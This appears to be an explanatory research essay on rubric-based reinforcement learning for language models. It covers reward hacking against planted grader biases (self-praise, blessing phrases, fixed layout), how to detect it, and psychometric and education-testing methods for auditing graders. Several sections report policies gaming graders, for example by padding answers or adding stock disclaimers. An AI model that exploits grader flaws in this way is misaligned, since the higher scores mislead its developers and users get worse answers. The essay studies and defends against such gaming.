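Real graders have many biases, which makes it hard to trace a policy's behaviour to any one of them. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) therefore introduced biases deliberately. They added 0.5 to an answer's ordinary rubric score whenever a second judge detected a chosen feature: particular words, phrases of blessing, praise for the answer itself or a fixed layout. They used the ordinary score as the reference for quality.

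Qwen3-4B was trained with each bias on HealthBench and on VerInstruct, a collection of instruction-following tasks. It learned to exploit the bonus in six of the eight combinations of bias and dataset. The onset of exploitation is the training step at which both the gap between the two scores and the feature's frequency among high-scoring answers had passed set thresholds.

| Tasks | Rewarded feature | Onset (step) | Odds ratio |
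|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Phrases of blessing | 68 | 1.02 |
| HealthBench | Particular words | 91 | 0.91 |
| VerInstruct | Particular words | 116 | 1.09 |
| VerInstruct | Fixed layout | 301 | 0.86 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 460 | 0.57 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 478 | 0.53 |

The odds ratio compares how often the feature appeared in good and poor answers during the first 60 steps, and a value below 1 means it was more common in poor ones. Features that accompanied good answers mostly took hold sooner, presumably because training reinforced them along with the good answers. Self-praise took more than 450 steps to emerge, so a short pilot run can't show that a grader is safe.

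The rubrics stayed the same throughout, so the damage came from the grader alone. Training without a planted bias raised the model's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4. From the same starting point, training with the self-praise bias lowered the score to 36.1, and training with the other two biases that the policy exploited raised it only to 44.4 and 43.2. A bonus of 0.5 is probably larger than most natural biases, so the experiment is better evidence of how exploitation develops than of how much harm to expect.

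Wang and colleagues also built a language-model agent that searches the training logs for exploitation without access to the separate scores. Its estimate of when exploitation began was off by at most 16 steps in five of the six runs and was 82 steps late in the other.

### Errors that a policy can learn to trigger

Random errors do less harm than systematic ones. If a grader credits 20 per cent of unmet criteria and rejects 10 per cent of met ones at random, a met criterion earns 0.9 on average and an unmet one 0.2, so the policy still gains by meeting it. Gupta and Joshi conclude that such noise mostly slows learning, although it can also lower the final result. They also describe an experiment with a systematic error, in which a checker for arithmetic problems accepted any answer containing the word "python". The policy trained with it solved 0.6 per cent of the problems, compared with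 85.6 per cent for one trained with a correct checker.

This helps explain some results that seem to contradict Mahmoud and colleagues. Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026), in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 models on medical, legal and financial rubrics with up to twelve different graders. The graders that agreed best with frontier models did not always produce the best policies. On HealthBench, the 8-billion-parameter policy scored 0.37 when GPT-OSS-20B graded its answers and 0.46 with Grok 4.20, although GPT-OSS-20B agreed better with the frontier models. The policy scored 0.45 with Gemma 4 26B, a cheap open model.

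Low agreement was still a useful sign that some graders should be avoided. Training with LFM2 24B, which agreed poorly, left the smallest policy well below its untrained score. But an 8-billion-parameter policy that graded its own answers also fell below its untrained score, despite respectable agreement. Plesner and colleagues measured agreement on a fixed set of answers and did not specifically test whether policies exploited the graders' biases. Their results justify trying a cheap grader only if it is checked during training.

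*Rubric Dropout* (2026) checks the training grader every 20 steps by having a stronger model from another family also mark the current policy's answers. The overclaim fraction is the share of criteria that the training grader credits and the stronger model rejects. A grader that is equally generous throughout training only shifts its score curve by a constant, so the warning sign is a widening gap between the two graders' curves.

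### How testers measure their markers

Examiners differ in severity too, and medical schools call the severe ones hawks and the lenient ones doves. McManus, Thompson and Mollon (2006), in *Assessment of examiner leniency and stringency*, studied 142,030 marks from the MRCP(UK) clinical examination, in which two examiners watched each candidate perform the same task. *Inter-rater reliability in clinical assessments* reports that examiner severity accounted for 12 per cent of the variation in that examination. In a communication skills test elsewhere, it accounted for 44 per cent, four times as much as the students' ability.

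A many-facet Rasch model estimates each examiner's severity and separates it from the quality of the work. For yes-or-no verdicts, the model is

$$\log \frac{P(\text{met})}{P(\text{not met})} = \theta_i - \rho_r - \delta_k$$

where $\theta_i$ is the quality of answer $i$, $\rho_r$ is the severity of grader $r$ and $\delta_k$ is the difficulty of criterion $k$. If quality is 1 and the other terms are 0, the answer meets the criterion with a probability of 73 per cent. With a grader whose severity is 1, the probability falls to 50 per cent.

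The model also predicts each rating, and ratings far from the prediction mark cases that graders judge erratically. In *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026) compared human raters with 17 language models on 1,600 news summaries. The two groups' estimates of quality correlated at 0.37, but their patterns of difficulty correlated at only 0.15. The language models had particular trouble judging whether a summary was consistent with its source. A developer who checks only the cases that people find hard would therefore miss many of a language model's mistakes.

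Generalizability theory divides the variation in scores among its sources, such as tasks, graders and occasions. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) distinguishes relative error, which changes the order of the answers, from absolute error, which also includes shifts that affect all answers equally. When only the order matters, the generalizability coefficient is

$$E\rho^2 = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{answer}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{answer}} + \sigma^2_{\text{relative error}}}$$

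where $\sigma^2_{\text{answer}}$ is the variance due to real differences between answers. GRPO depends on relative error, since it subtracts the group's mean. A grader that takes 0.1 off every answer leaves the advantages unchanged, but one that takes 0.1 off only the concise answers does not.

### Twelve models as essay markers

Sunkavalli (2026) applied these methods to twelve language models in *LLM Judges as Raters*, registering the hypotheses before collecting the data. Each model gave three scores to each of 977 Portuguese practice essays for Brazil's national secondary-school examination, and most of the models also scored 1,400 English essays.

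On the Portuguese essays, the most lenient model averaged 30 points above the human scores on a 1,000-point scale, and the most severe averaged 189 points below them. Yet every model's scores correlated with the human scores at between 0.47 and 0.56, because correlation ignores a constant offset. All five model version changes that Sunkavalli examined shifted severity, one by 133 points. GRPO would cancel a uniform shift like this, but a chart of average reward over a long run would show a jump that the policy did not cause.

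Two of the registered predictions failed. The first was that correcting for severity would change the models' ranking by more than chance would allow, but it did not. The second was that agreement with human scores would stay the same when versions changed, but it shifted in four of the five cases. The human scores on the Portuguese essays are a rough reference because they came from public essay-correction websites.

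Sunkavalli's variance estimates also show what a developer gains from repeated grading. Within one essay prompt, real differences between essays had a variance of 13,716. Disagreement among models about particular essays added 3,471, and differences between repeated scorings by the same model added 1,877. The coefficients below are calculated from these figures.

| Way of scoring | Generalizability coefficient |
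|---|---|
| One model, once | 0.72 |
| One model, average of ten scorings | 0.79 |
| Three models, once each | 0.88 |

Grading again with the same model removes little of the error, because the model tends to repeat the same biases. Even three different models can make the same mistake. Four sets of English essays had two trained markers, and the best language model came closer to the human scores than a second marker did on only one of them.

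Halo occurs when an overall impression influences the marks for separate qualities. It is still unclear whether models show more of it than trained people, because two of Sunkavalli's comparisons gave opposite results. Scoring each quality in a separate call roughly halved the effect. This matters for rubric rewards because developers often have the grader judge all the criteria in one call to save money.

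### A reliable score with a missing facet

None of these methods can detect a missing facet, because they start from verdicts on the criteria that the rubric already has. Cronbach's alpha, the usual measure of internal consistency, shows why. For $K$ criteria, it is

$$\alpha = \frac{K}{K-1}\left(1 - \frac{\sum_k \sigma_k^2}{\sigma_{\text{total}}^2}\right)$$

where $\sigma_k^2$ is the variance of the verdicts on criterion $k$ and $\sigma_{\text{total}}^2$ is the variance of the total score. Alpha is high when answers that meet one criterion tend to meet the others.

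Suppose a fever rubric contains only the six home-care criteria, and a perfect grader applies it to eight invented answers:

| Home-care criteria met | Number of answers | Number with the right triage advice |
|---|---|---|
| All six | 2 | 1 |
| All but room temperature | 2 | 1 |
| Fluids only | 2 | 1 |
| None | 2 | 1 |

The variances of the six criteria add up to 1.375 and the variance of the total is 6.5, so alpha is 0.95, above the 0.7 that testers often treat as acceptable. But the score doesn't help identify which answers give the right triage advice, since half the answers at every score level do. Adding a triage criterion would improve the rubric but lower alpha to 0.89, so someone deleting criteria to raise alpha would delete triage first.

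Factor analysis, which looks for groups of criteria whose verdicts rise and fall together, would find home care but nothing about triage. An item response model would also miss triage. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2026) calls the quantity its model estimates "latent genuine quality", but the model infers it from the judge's own ratings. More graders would not help, because they would all answer the same six questions.

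### Statistics that move when the answers change

Even for the criteria a rubric includes, alpha reflects the answers as much as the rubric or the grader. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, tested this with short science answers built from known points, so the correct verdicts were certain. Claude Haiku 4.5 marked them against ten-item checklists and got 4.72 per cent of its usable verdicts wrong. KR-20, the version of alpha for yes-or-no items, was 0.5223 for its verdicts and 0.5231 for the correct ones.

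The near match is partly a coincidence. Random errors at the same rates would have lowered KR-20 to about 0.47, but Haiku's errors clustered within answers, which made its verdicts look more consistent. A grader with a strong halo effect could therefore appear more reliable because of its mistakes. When Zhu held the error rate fixed in simulations and varied only how much the answers differed in quality, KR-20 ranged from 0.01 to 0.68.

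Zhu did not study training, but training changes how much a policy's answers differ. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) reports that when all the answers in a group tied, they had almost always all met every criterion. In *RARE* (2026), which trains a model to write scripts, all eight answers earned full credit on more and more of the original criteria as training continued.

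In the home-care example, suppose training produces eight answers that all meet the first five criteria, and four of them also mention room temperature. Alpha falls from 0.95 to 0, even though the rubric hasn't changed and the grader is still perfect. Half the answers may give the wrong triage advice. The generalizability coefficient would also fall. If the variance in quality among the Brazilian essays had been a tenth as large, with the same amount of error, the coefficient for one model scoring once would have been 0.20 instead of 0.72.

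A reliability figure measured before training can't show how well a grader tells the policy's later answers apart. The developer should have experts mark a fresh sample at several checkpoints and record how often the grader wrongly credits each criterion and how often it wrongly rejects it. In Zhu's experiment, Haiku credited 10.4 per cent of the points missing from an answer but rejected only 0.1 per cent of those present. Five of the 130 checklist items produced 25 of the 85 errors, so rewording those five would be a sensible first step.

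## Comparing rubric scores with judgments made without the rubric

The gap in the home-care rubric was visible in the eight-answer example only because the table also listed which answers had the right triage advice. In a real project, someone has to provide that information by judging the answers without seeing the rubric.

### Two ways of measuring the same quality

Convergent evidence is agreement between different measures of the same quality, and discriminant evidence is weaker agreement between measures of different qualities. *Comparative judgement in education research* (Jones and Davies, 2023) cites a mathematics test with open-ended questions that provided both kinds of evidence, because students' mathematics grades predicted their test scores but their English grades did not. If English grades had also predicted the scores, the test might have been rewarding good prose.

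The psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske put both kinds of evidence into one table, the multitrait-multimethod matrix. It shows the correlations among several qualities, each measured by the same set of methods. In the invented matrix below, a panel of doctors and a grader using a fever rubric have scored the same answers for triage and for home care. The figures in brackets are reliabilities, which show how well each measure agrees with a repeat of itself.

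| | Rubric, triage | Rubric, home care | Doctors, triage | Doctors, home care |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rubric, triage | (0.90) | | | |
| Rubric, home care | 0.60 | (0.92) | | |
| Doctors, triage | 0.35 | 0.20 | (0.85) | |
| Doctors, home care | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.25 | (0.88) |

*Occupational Safety within Non-Routine Manufacturing Processes* (2025), a work on ergonomic assessments, sets out Campbell and Fiske's rules for reading such a table. The reliabilities should be the highest figures. Two measures of the same quality should correlate clearly above zero, and more strongly than either does with the other method's measures of different qualities. The home-care scores pass because the rubric's scores and the doctors' ratings correlate at 0.70, above both 0.20 and 0.50. The triage scores fail because the rubric's triage score correlates at 0.35 with the doctors' triage rating but at 0.50 with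 their home-care rating. The triage criteria seem to measure how thorough an answer is better than whether its decision is correct.

Language models can fail in the same way. *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (2023) reports correlations between experts' and two OpenAI models' ratings of summaries on coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. The experts' coherence ratings correlated at 0.65 with both GPT-4's coherence ratings and its fluency ratings. Their fluency ratings correlated more strongly with GPT-4's coherence ratings (0.75) than with its fluency ratings (0.60). GPT-4 could evidently recognise a good summary, but its scores did not separate coherence from fluency.

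The matrix cannot include a quality that the rubric omits. The rubric does not score relevance, for example, so there is no score to compare with the doctors' relevance rating. Finding an omission requires a judgment of the whole answer.

### Picking the better of two whole answers

Assessors can judge work without the rubric by giving it an overall mark or by comparative judgement, in which they see two pieces of work and say which is better. Comparative judgement relies on an idea Louis Thurstone published in 1927, that people are more consistent when they compare two things than when they rate one alone. It also removes the effect of severity, since strict and lenient assessors alike have to pick one of the two. Wheadon, Barmby and colleagues (2020) applied the method to schoolchildren's writing in England in *A comparative judgement approach to the large-scale assessment of primary writing*.

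A Bradley-Terry model turns the choices into a scale. If two pieces of work have scores $v_A$ and $v_B$, the model gives the probability that an assessor prefers A as

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{e^{v_A - v_B}}{1 + e^{v_A - v_B}}$$

and a program finds the scores that best fit all the choices. In an example from Jones and Davies, student A scores 1.65, student C 1.54 and student B −0.72. The model expects A to beat B 91 per cent of the time and C only 53 per cent of the time. Close pairs are more informative. A comparison adds $p(1-p)$ to the precision of a score, where $p$ is the probability above, and this comes to 0.25 for A against C but 0.08 for A against B.

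Fifty answers form 1,225 possible pairs, but the usual guideline of ten comparisons per answer requires only 500. Kinnear, Jones and Davies (2025), in *Comparative judgement as a research tool*, analysed 101 datasets and found that ten is generally enough. They recommend a reliability of at least 0.8 on the standard measure, which compares the spread of the scores with their standard errors.

Examiners' judgments can be reliable and still share a bias. In *Exploring the Validity of Comparative Judgement* (2022), a study by an English examination board, ten experienced examiners ranked scripts from a physical education examination for 16-year-olds, four at a time, from best to worst. The resulting scale had a reliability of 0.8, and for 40 randomly chosen scripts its scores correlated at 0.92 with the ordinary marks. The researchers also prepared two versions of each of 40 other scripts, differing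 only in one feature that the mark scheme ignores. Replacing wrong answers with blanks lowered a script's judged quality by the equivalent of about five marks out of 60, although both earn no marks. More legible handwriting raised it by nearly five marks, but this result was borderline, and only ten scripts tested each feature. Better spelling and a neater page made little difference.

*Critiquing the rationales for using comparative judgement* disputes the idea that the method is "intrinsically valid" because experts make the choices. In a reply on a Loughborough University blog, researchers who use the method largely agree that this idea would be a weak basis for major reforms. They also report the critics' worry that school pupils' rankings sometimes correlate with the experts'. The correlation alone can't show whether pupils recognise good work or both groups respond to the same surface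 features.

Experts can also apply the rubric when they are supposed to judge without it. *How do judges in comparative judgement exercises make their judgements* describes pilot exercises in which examiners mostly went through the scripts question by question and applied the mark scheme's requirements. The doctors who wrote a rubric are therefore a poor choice for judging answers without it, because they will probably look for their own criteria.

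### A model that wins on the rubric and loses without it

After measuring grader error, Mahmoud and colleagues compared the answers of the medical policy trained with the strong grader to the untrained model's answers on 500 prompts. Their three frontier models judged every pair twice, once with the rubric and once without it. The judges preferred the trained model on 85.8 per cent of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4 per cent when they didn't.

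The rubric-free judges also scored each answer from 1 to 7 on five dimensions and overall:

| Dimension | Untrained model | Trained model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

These judges did not see the rubric for each prompt, but their instructions named the five dimensions and warned that a long list with several errors should score lower than a short, accurate answer. The comparison is therefore between a detailed list of what an answer should contain and a brief general rubric that includes conciseness. Different instructions might have produced a smaller preference for the untrained model. The judges also gave all their scores in one call, so an answer's length could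 have lowered its marks for relevance and accuracy. This halo effect can't fully explain the result, because completeness rose while the other marks fell.

To explain the reversal, Mahmoud and colleagues had a language model classify 12,956 criteria. As mentioned earlier, presence-based criteria carried 90.2 per cent of the weight and absence-based criteria 8.6 per cent. During training, the share of presence-based criteria that the policy met rose from 27.6 to 42.5 per cent, while the share for absence-based criteria fell from 51.6 to 49.6 per cent. The largest gain, from 25.6 to 60.4 per cent, was on criteria for safety disclaimers, which a policy can meet on almost any medical question with one stock sentence.

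Rubric writers can list what an answer should contain more easily than the faults it might have. A broad criterion such as "Contains no false medical statement" covers every possible falsehood, but the grader then has to check every claim in the answer instead of looking for a particular one. The yes-or-no verdict is also the same for one false claim as for nine. Criteria that ask the grader to verify correctness held only 3.6 per cent of the weight. This somewhat understates how much the rubrics check accuracy, since a criterion that requires a specific true statement also checks that statement.

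The policy's answers grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters on average, and they contained more claims and more incorrect claims. Mahmoud and colleagues compared answers to the same prompt at different stages of training and calculated how closely the score on each kind of criterion followed these changes:

| Correlation with | Presence-based score | Absence-based score |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.53 | −0.01 |
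| Number of claims | 0.44 | 0.00 |
| Number of incorrect claims | 0.20 | −0.08 |
| Share of claims that are incorrect | −0.01 | −0.12 |

The last row suggests that there were more errors because there were more claims, and that the average claim was about as accurate as before. The judges scored factual correctness by counting errors, so an answer with one or two incorrect claims earns a 5 and an answer with five or more earns a 1. A policy that makes three times as many claims with the same error rate will score lower. Counting errors is defensible in medicine, where a patient might act on any of the claims, but it means that the fall in factual correctness and the growth in length are largely the same finding.

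Mahmoud and colleagues call this evidence correlational, and the weighted sum may also be partly responsible. Their check on HealthBench adds less evidence than it appears to. The trained policy lost only 0.24 points overall on HealthBench, and they describe the weaker effects as consistent with its more balanced rubrics, in which absence-based criteria hold 22.5 per cent of the weight. But the policy had not trained on those rubrics and the rubric-free judges did not see them, so their balance can't explain why those judges were less critical. A more likely reason is that the policy's answers to HealthBench prompts grew much less, from 2,067 to 3,444 characters.

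### Reading the largest residuals

An overall preference for the untrained model shows that something is wrong without showing what. To find out, a developer can collect rubric-free judgments on a sample of answers and fit a line that predicts them from the rubric scores:

$$J_i = a + b R_i + e_i$$

Here $J_i$ is the rubric-free judgment of answer $i$, either a rating or a Bradley-Terry score, and $R_i$ is the answer's rubric score. The residual $e_i$ is the part of the judgment that the rubric score doesn't predict. The rubric overrates answers with large negative residuals and underrates those with large positive ones.

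In this invented example, a panel rated six answers to one parent's question from 0 to 10. The best-fitting line is $J = 1.5 + 5R$.

| Answer | Rubric score | Panel's rating | Predicted rating | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 5 | 4 | +1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 3 | 4 | −1 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 7 | 5 | +2 |
| 4 | 0.7 | 3 | 5 | −2 |
| 5 | 0.9 | 8 | 6 | +2 |
| 6 | 0.9 | 4 | 6 | −2 |

The rubric score accounts for only 18 per cent of the variation in the ratings. The developer asks two readers who haven't seen the rubric to read answers 3 to 6 and each write down what separates the good ones from the bad ones. If both write that answers 4 and 6 digress into teething and vaccines, relevance is the candidate for the missing facet.

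To test the candidate explanation, another person rates the relevance of every answer, and the developer adds that rating to the equation. If answers 1, 3 and 5 are relevant and the others are not, the two predictors together account for 94 per cent of the variation. That figure is weak evidence for the explanation, because the readers found the explanation in these same answers, and a fair test needs a new batch. Jones and Davies describe a similar use of regression, in which researchers coded features of people's explanations of mathematical proof and checked which features predicted the comparative judgement scores.

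Several precautions make the residuals easier to trust:

- **Compare answers within each prompt.** The developer should subtract the prompt's average from both scores before fitting the line. When Mahmoud and colleagues pooled all their prompts, the link between rubric scores and incorrect claims disappeared, because hard prompts had both lower scores and more errors.
- **Check that the judgments repeat.** If half the panel finds answer 4 poor and the other half likes it, its residual may be noise. The answers to read first are those on which both halves depart from the rubric in the same direction.
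- **Rule out the other faults.** If the readers name a quality that already has a criterion, the grader may have misjudged it, or the criterion may have too little weight.
- **Vary the sources.** If every answer in the sample wanders equally, relevance leaves no trace in the residuals. The sample should include the untrained model, several checkpoints and some answers written by doctors.

The readers are essential because statistics alone can show that something is missing, but not what it is. *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* removed the four rated qualities from a set of automatic scores for summaries and analysed what remained. Some of the scores still clustered together, which suggests that they reflect a further quality, but the clusters did not show which one.

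### When rubric-free judges disagree with each other

The method's weak point is the judgment on the left-hand side of the equation. The ProRubric study, *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, had two language models compare the untrained 4-billion-parameter model with policies trained on a weighted sum. Each judge saw every pair in both orders, and the researchers left out ties and inconsistent choices. The table shows how often each judge preferred the untrained model.

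| Field | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT-5.6-luna |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 65.7% | 93.6% |
| Science | 1.2% | 90.3% |
| Dialogue | 24.3% | 44.9% |
| Writing | 0.0% | 1.4% |

In science, a developer who used only DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the judge would conclude that training had greatly improved the model, while one who used only GPT-5.6-luna would conclude that training had made it worse. GPT-5.6-luna's result was less decisive than its percentage suggests, since 134 of its 300 science comparisons were ties or inconsistent.

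DeepSeek-V4-Pro detected the padding. When the researchers had it judge the same science answers on separate qualities, it rated the trained policy's answers as avoiding repetition and useless material at most 1 per cent of the time, compared with 35 to 42 per cent for the untrained model's. It still preferred the trained policy's answer in 262 of 300 pairs. The researchers conclude that it gave more weight to the extra completeness than to the added length, and that GPT-5.6-luna did not.

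An overall preference thus has weights too, although nobody has written them down. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) describes the gap that a judge perceives between two answers as

$$\Delta_{\text{overall}} = \alpha_m \Delta_m + Z_m$$

where $\Delta_m$ is the gap on quality $m$, $\alpha_m$ is the weight that the judge gives it, and $Z_m$ is the combined effect of everything else. Someone who sees only the preference can't separate the two terms. Suppose that a trained policy's answer leads by 2 points on completeness and trails by 3 on focus. A judge with weights of 0.7 and 0.3 finds it better by 0.5, and a judge with equal weights finds it worse by 0.5. If training changes every answer in this way, the two judges will disagree on every pair, even though they see the same strengths and faults. Rates as far apart as 1.2 and 90.3 per cent therefore don't require wildly different standards.

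A general preference for long answers is probably not the cause. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 21 model judges with about 541,000 judgments and found that length alone had very little effect, below 0.011 on its measure of bias. But all those judgments used one set of instructions for comparing pairs, and the judges' rankings changed by up to 14 places between benchmarks. A judge that ignores length on everyday questions could still favor long answers in science.

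Model judges may also miss some faults. Chen and colleagues made small edits to answers. Some edits changed only the register, while others changed the meaning in a direction that human annotators had confirmed. Seven judges averaged 0.945 for ignoring the changes of register but only 0.319 for responding to the changes of meaning. They usually detected edits that made a claim broader but mostly missed edits that made a claim more certain. Such a judge might well accept the sentence that a smiling baby is very unlikely to be seriously ill, and its preferences would then reveal no gap in the rubric.

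Human experts are needed for this reason, although they have their own preferences. The English examiners marked down blanks, and people show halo effects too. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) has its judges assess one criterion at a time to avoid halo effects, but this can't be done for an overall judgment, because the general impression is what's being measured.

Experts add knowledge of the subject. A paediatrician can tell whether a claim is true and how much harm an answer could do by omitting a danger sign. Mahmoud and colleagues compared their panel with medical experts only on single criteria, so we don't know whether doctors would share the panel's preference for the untrained model. Parents may judge clarity better than doctors, since parents have to find the decision in the answer.

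### What a disagreement can establish

If a careful grader has confirmed the verdicts and a panel of doctors still prefers the lower-scoring answers, the rubric doesn't rank answers as these doctors would. The developer then can't present a higher reward as better advice by their standard. The cause is still unclear, because a missing facet, a badly chosen weight and a sum that lets tips make up for a wrong decision can all produce the same reversal. Reading the residuals narrows down the cause, and adding a criterion that seems to be missing and retraining would test whether its absence caused the reversal.

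Agreement between rubric scores and judgments made without the rubric is weaker evidence of a complete rubric than it looks, because the judges may overlook the same facet as the rubric's writer, or the sampled answers may not differ on that facet.

Some disagreements between rubric-free judges concern facts. An expert can check whether a claim is false, and a judge that rewarded a false claim was wrong. Judges may also disagree about whether a fuller answer is worth three times the reading. That depends on the construct, so the developer has to settle it when stating what the score should mean. Adding more judges would only show how opinion divides. For a survey of research methods, where readers want every method listed, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's preference for fuller answers may be right. For a parent with a feverish baby, the paediatricians gave relevance and clarity a combined quarter of the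 weight, so a judge that overlooks padding is applying a different standard from theirs.

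## Checking gains on criteria that training never used

When American states began to reward and punish schools for their test results, scores often rose within a few years. Researchers asked whether this was score inflation, in which scores rise more than learning does. To detect it, they compare gains on the original test with gains on an audit test, a second test of the same subject that nobody has prepared the pupils for.

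The National Research Council's *Incentives and Test-Based Accountability in Education* (2011) gives the example of a test that covers three quarters of a subject. If teachers move lesson time from the untested quarter to the rest, scores can rise while pupils learn less of that quarter, and the test can't show the loss. Similarly, a rubric that omits a facet of the construct can't show whether a model has become worse on that facet.

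### An old test brought back after four years

*The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement* (Koretz, Linn and colleagues, 1991) reports on third-graders in a large, poor urban district that published its schools' results. The district had replaced one commercial multiple-choice test with another after 1986. In 1990 the researchers gave the old test again to 840 pupils in 36 schools. The scores below are grade equivalents, in which 3.7 is average for a third-grader in spring and each 0.1 is a month of schooling.

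| Mathematics test | Median school's score |
|---|---|
| Old test, 1986 (last year of official use) | 4.25 |
| New test, 1987 (first year) | 3.7 |
| New test, 1990 | 4.3 |
| Old test, given again in 1990 | 3.8 |

By 1990, scores on the new test had returned to the 1986 level, but pupils scored four months lower on the old test than their predecessors had. With up-to-date norms for the old test, the gap between the two tests in 1990 was six months.

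Pupils might have made less effort on a test that didn't count. To check, the researchers gave another group a parallel form of the new test, with different questions of the same kind. The median mathematics score was 4.8, against 4.9 on the official test, so low effort is an unlikely explanation. A further group took a test with the same content but other formats, such as open-ended questions. Even after the researchers adjusted for its difficulty by trying it in two other districts, pupils scored seven months lower on it in mathematics and three months lower in reading.

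The reading results were less consistent, because pupils who took both the old and the new reading test in 1990 got the same median grade equivalent. *Source of Lake Wobegon*, a critique of this research, also objects that the study did not name the district or the tests. The researchers had promised confidentiality, and another district withdrew weeks before testing because it feared the political consequences. The objection is fair, and it makes the later studies of named states more important.

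### State gains against the national assessment

In the early 1990s, Kentucky introduced a state test with rewards and sanctions for schools. The test relied mainly on written answers and practical tasks, so its problems can't be blamed on multiple-choice questions. The legislature required it to reflect the frameworks of the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a national test with no such rewards or sanctions. NAEP was therefore a good audit test.

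*Adapting Educational Measurement to the Demands of Test-Based Accountability* (Koretz, 2015) reports that after two years, fourth-grade reading scores had risen by about three quarters of a standard deviation on Kentucky's state test and not at all on NAEP. After three years, mathematics gains were about four times as large on the state test as on NAEP. The National Research Council adds that Kentucky's NAEP gains in mathematics were typical of other states, and that gains in high school did not appear in scores on the ACT, a college admissions test. Only 16 per cent of Kentucky teachers said that broad improvements in knowledge and skill had contributed a great deal to their school's gains, while more than half said the same of familiarity with the test.

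Kentucky's pupils did improve later. *Ky.'s 1998 NAEP Gains Declared Statistically Significant* (Hoff, 1999) reports that fourth-grade reading scores on NAEP were significantly higher in 1998 than in 1994, even after a check on the effect of excluding some pupils. *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?*, a RAND study, compared Texas's state scores with NAEP and found evidence of inflation similar to Kentucky's. But when the Center on Education Policy compared many states between 2003 and 2007, scores generally rose on both state tests and NAEP, with smaller gains on NAEP. Inflated scores can therefore reflect some real learning.

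A gap between two tests can also arise because one matches the curriculum better. Koretz concedes that most of these studies can't tell such causes apart, but argues that a large gap between tests meant to support the same conclusion makes inflation likely.

### Questions that repeat

Teachers can prepare pupils narrowly only if they can predict the test. Koretz describes a study of mathematics tests in New York and Massachusetts which found that, over three years, the tests covered between 58 and 90 per cent of the official standards. Questions on the same standard could also be very similar. One New York standard covered using percentages to work out taxes, discounts, interest and tips. Of 12 questions on it over five years, 11 gave a base amount and a percentage and asked for the product or the new total.

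Another standard required pupils to compare numbers in scientific notation, and four of its five questions asked for the largest of four numbers with base 10. A pupil could answer these without knowing what an exponent is, by choosing the number with the largest exponent and, if exponents tied, the one with the larger number in front. Koretz also cites research that found pupils gained more on the material that had carried the most weight in earlier years.

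### Two sets of weights

Koretz, McCaffrey and Hamilton (2001), in *Toward a Framework for Validating Gains Under High-Stakes Conditions*, offer a way to tell real gains from inflated ones. They treat a test as a bundle of performance elements, which are all the things that affect a score. Each element has a test weight, which is how strongly it moves the score, and a target weight, which is how much it matters to the conclusion that people draw. If element $i$ changes by $\Delta_i$, the two gains are

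$$\Delta_{\text{test}} = \sum_i w_i^{\text{test}}\,\Delta_i \qquad\qquad \Delta_{\text{target}} = \sum_i w_i^{\text{target}}\,\Delta_i$$

and the inflation is the difference between them:

$$\Delta_{\text{test}} - \Delta_{\text{target}} = \sum_i \big(w_i^{\text{test}} - w_i^{\text{target}}\big)\,\Delta_i$$

Suppose training moves a policy from giving Answer A in the invented fever example, which is short and sound, to giving Answer B, which is long and misses the urgency. The rubric checks only one fact, the fever threshold, so we have to split accuracy into the threshold and the answer's other statements. Assume the threshold should carry 0.05 of accuracy's 0.25 weight, and Answer B earns three quarters of the credit for its other statements.

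| Element | Test weight | Target weight | Change from A to B | Rubric gain | Target gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triage decision | 0.20 | 0.35 | −1 | −0.20 | −0.35 |
| Fever threshold | 0.10 | 0.05 | −1 | −0.10 | −0.05 |
| Other statements | 0 | 0.20 | −0.25 | 0 | −0.05 |
| Relevance | 0 | 0.15 | −0.6 | 0 | −0.09 |
| Clarity | 0 | 0.10 | −0.8 | 0 | −0.08 |
| Home-care information | 0.60 | 0.15 | +4/6 | +0.40 | +0.10 |
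| Disclaimer | 0.10 | 0 | +1 | +0.10 | 0 |
| **Total** | **1.00** | **1.00** | | **+0.20** | **−0.52** |

The rubric score rises by 0.20 while the target value falls by 0.52, so the inflation is 0.72. Home care accounts for 0.30 of it, which is its excess test weight (0.45) multiplied by its change (two thirds). Relevance and clarity together account for 0.17.

An element that doesn't change during training doesn't inflate the measured gain, even if the rubric weights it wrongly. For example, leaving relevance out of a rubric causes no inflation as long as the policy's answers stay equally relevant. An audit before training can't show whether they will.

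Koretz, McCaffrey and Hamilton also distinguish two ways in which teaching inflates scores. Reallocation shifts effort from important elements with low test weights to elements with higher weights, as when a policy improves home care and neglects triage. Pupils do get better at what the test emphasises, but it is a mistake to infer that they have improved as much across the whole subject. Coaching exploits incidental features of the test. Koretz mentions a preparation book that told pupils to memorise common side lengths of right-angled triangles, such as 3, 4 and 5, which lets them answer correctly without understanding the Pythagorean theorem. Similarly, a policy might quote the fever threshold in every answer but never use it to judge the child's temperature.

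An audit for reallocation has to look at what the rubric neglects. To expose coaching, an audit has to use a different test of what the rubric already covers. For example, a prompt could give a temperature just below the fever threshold and ask whether it is a fever.

### Why audit criteria must differ in kind

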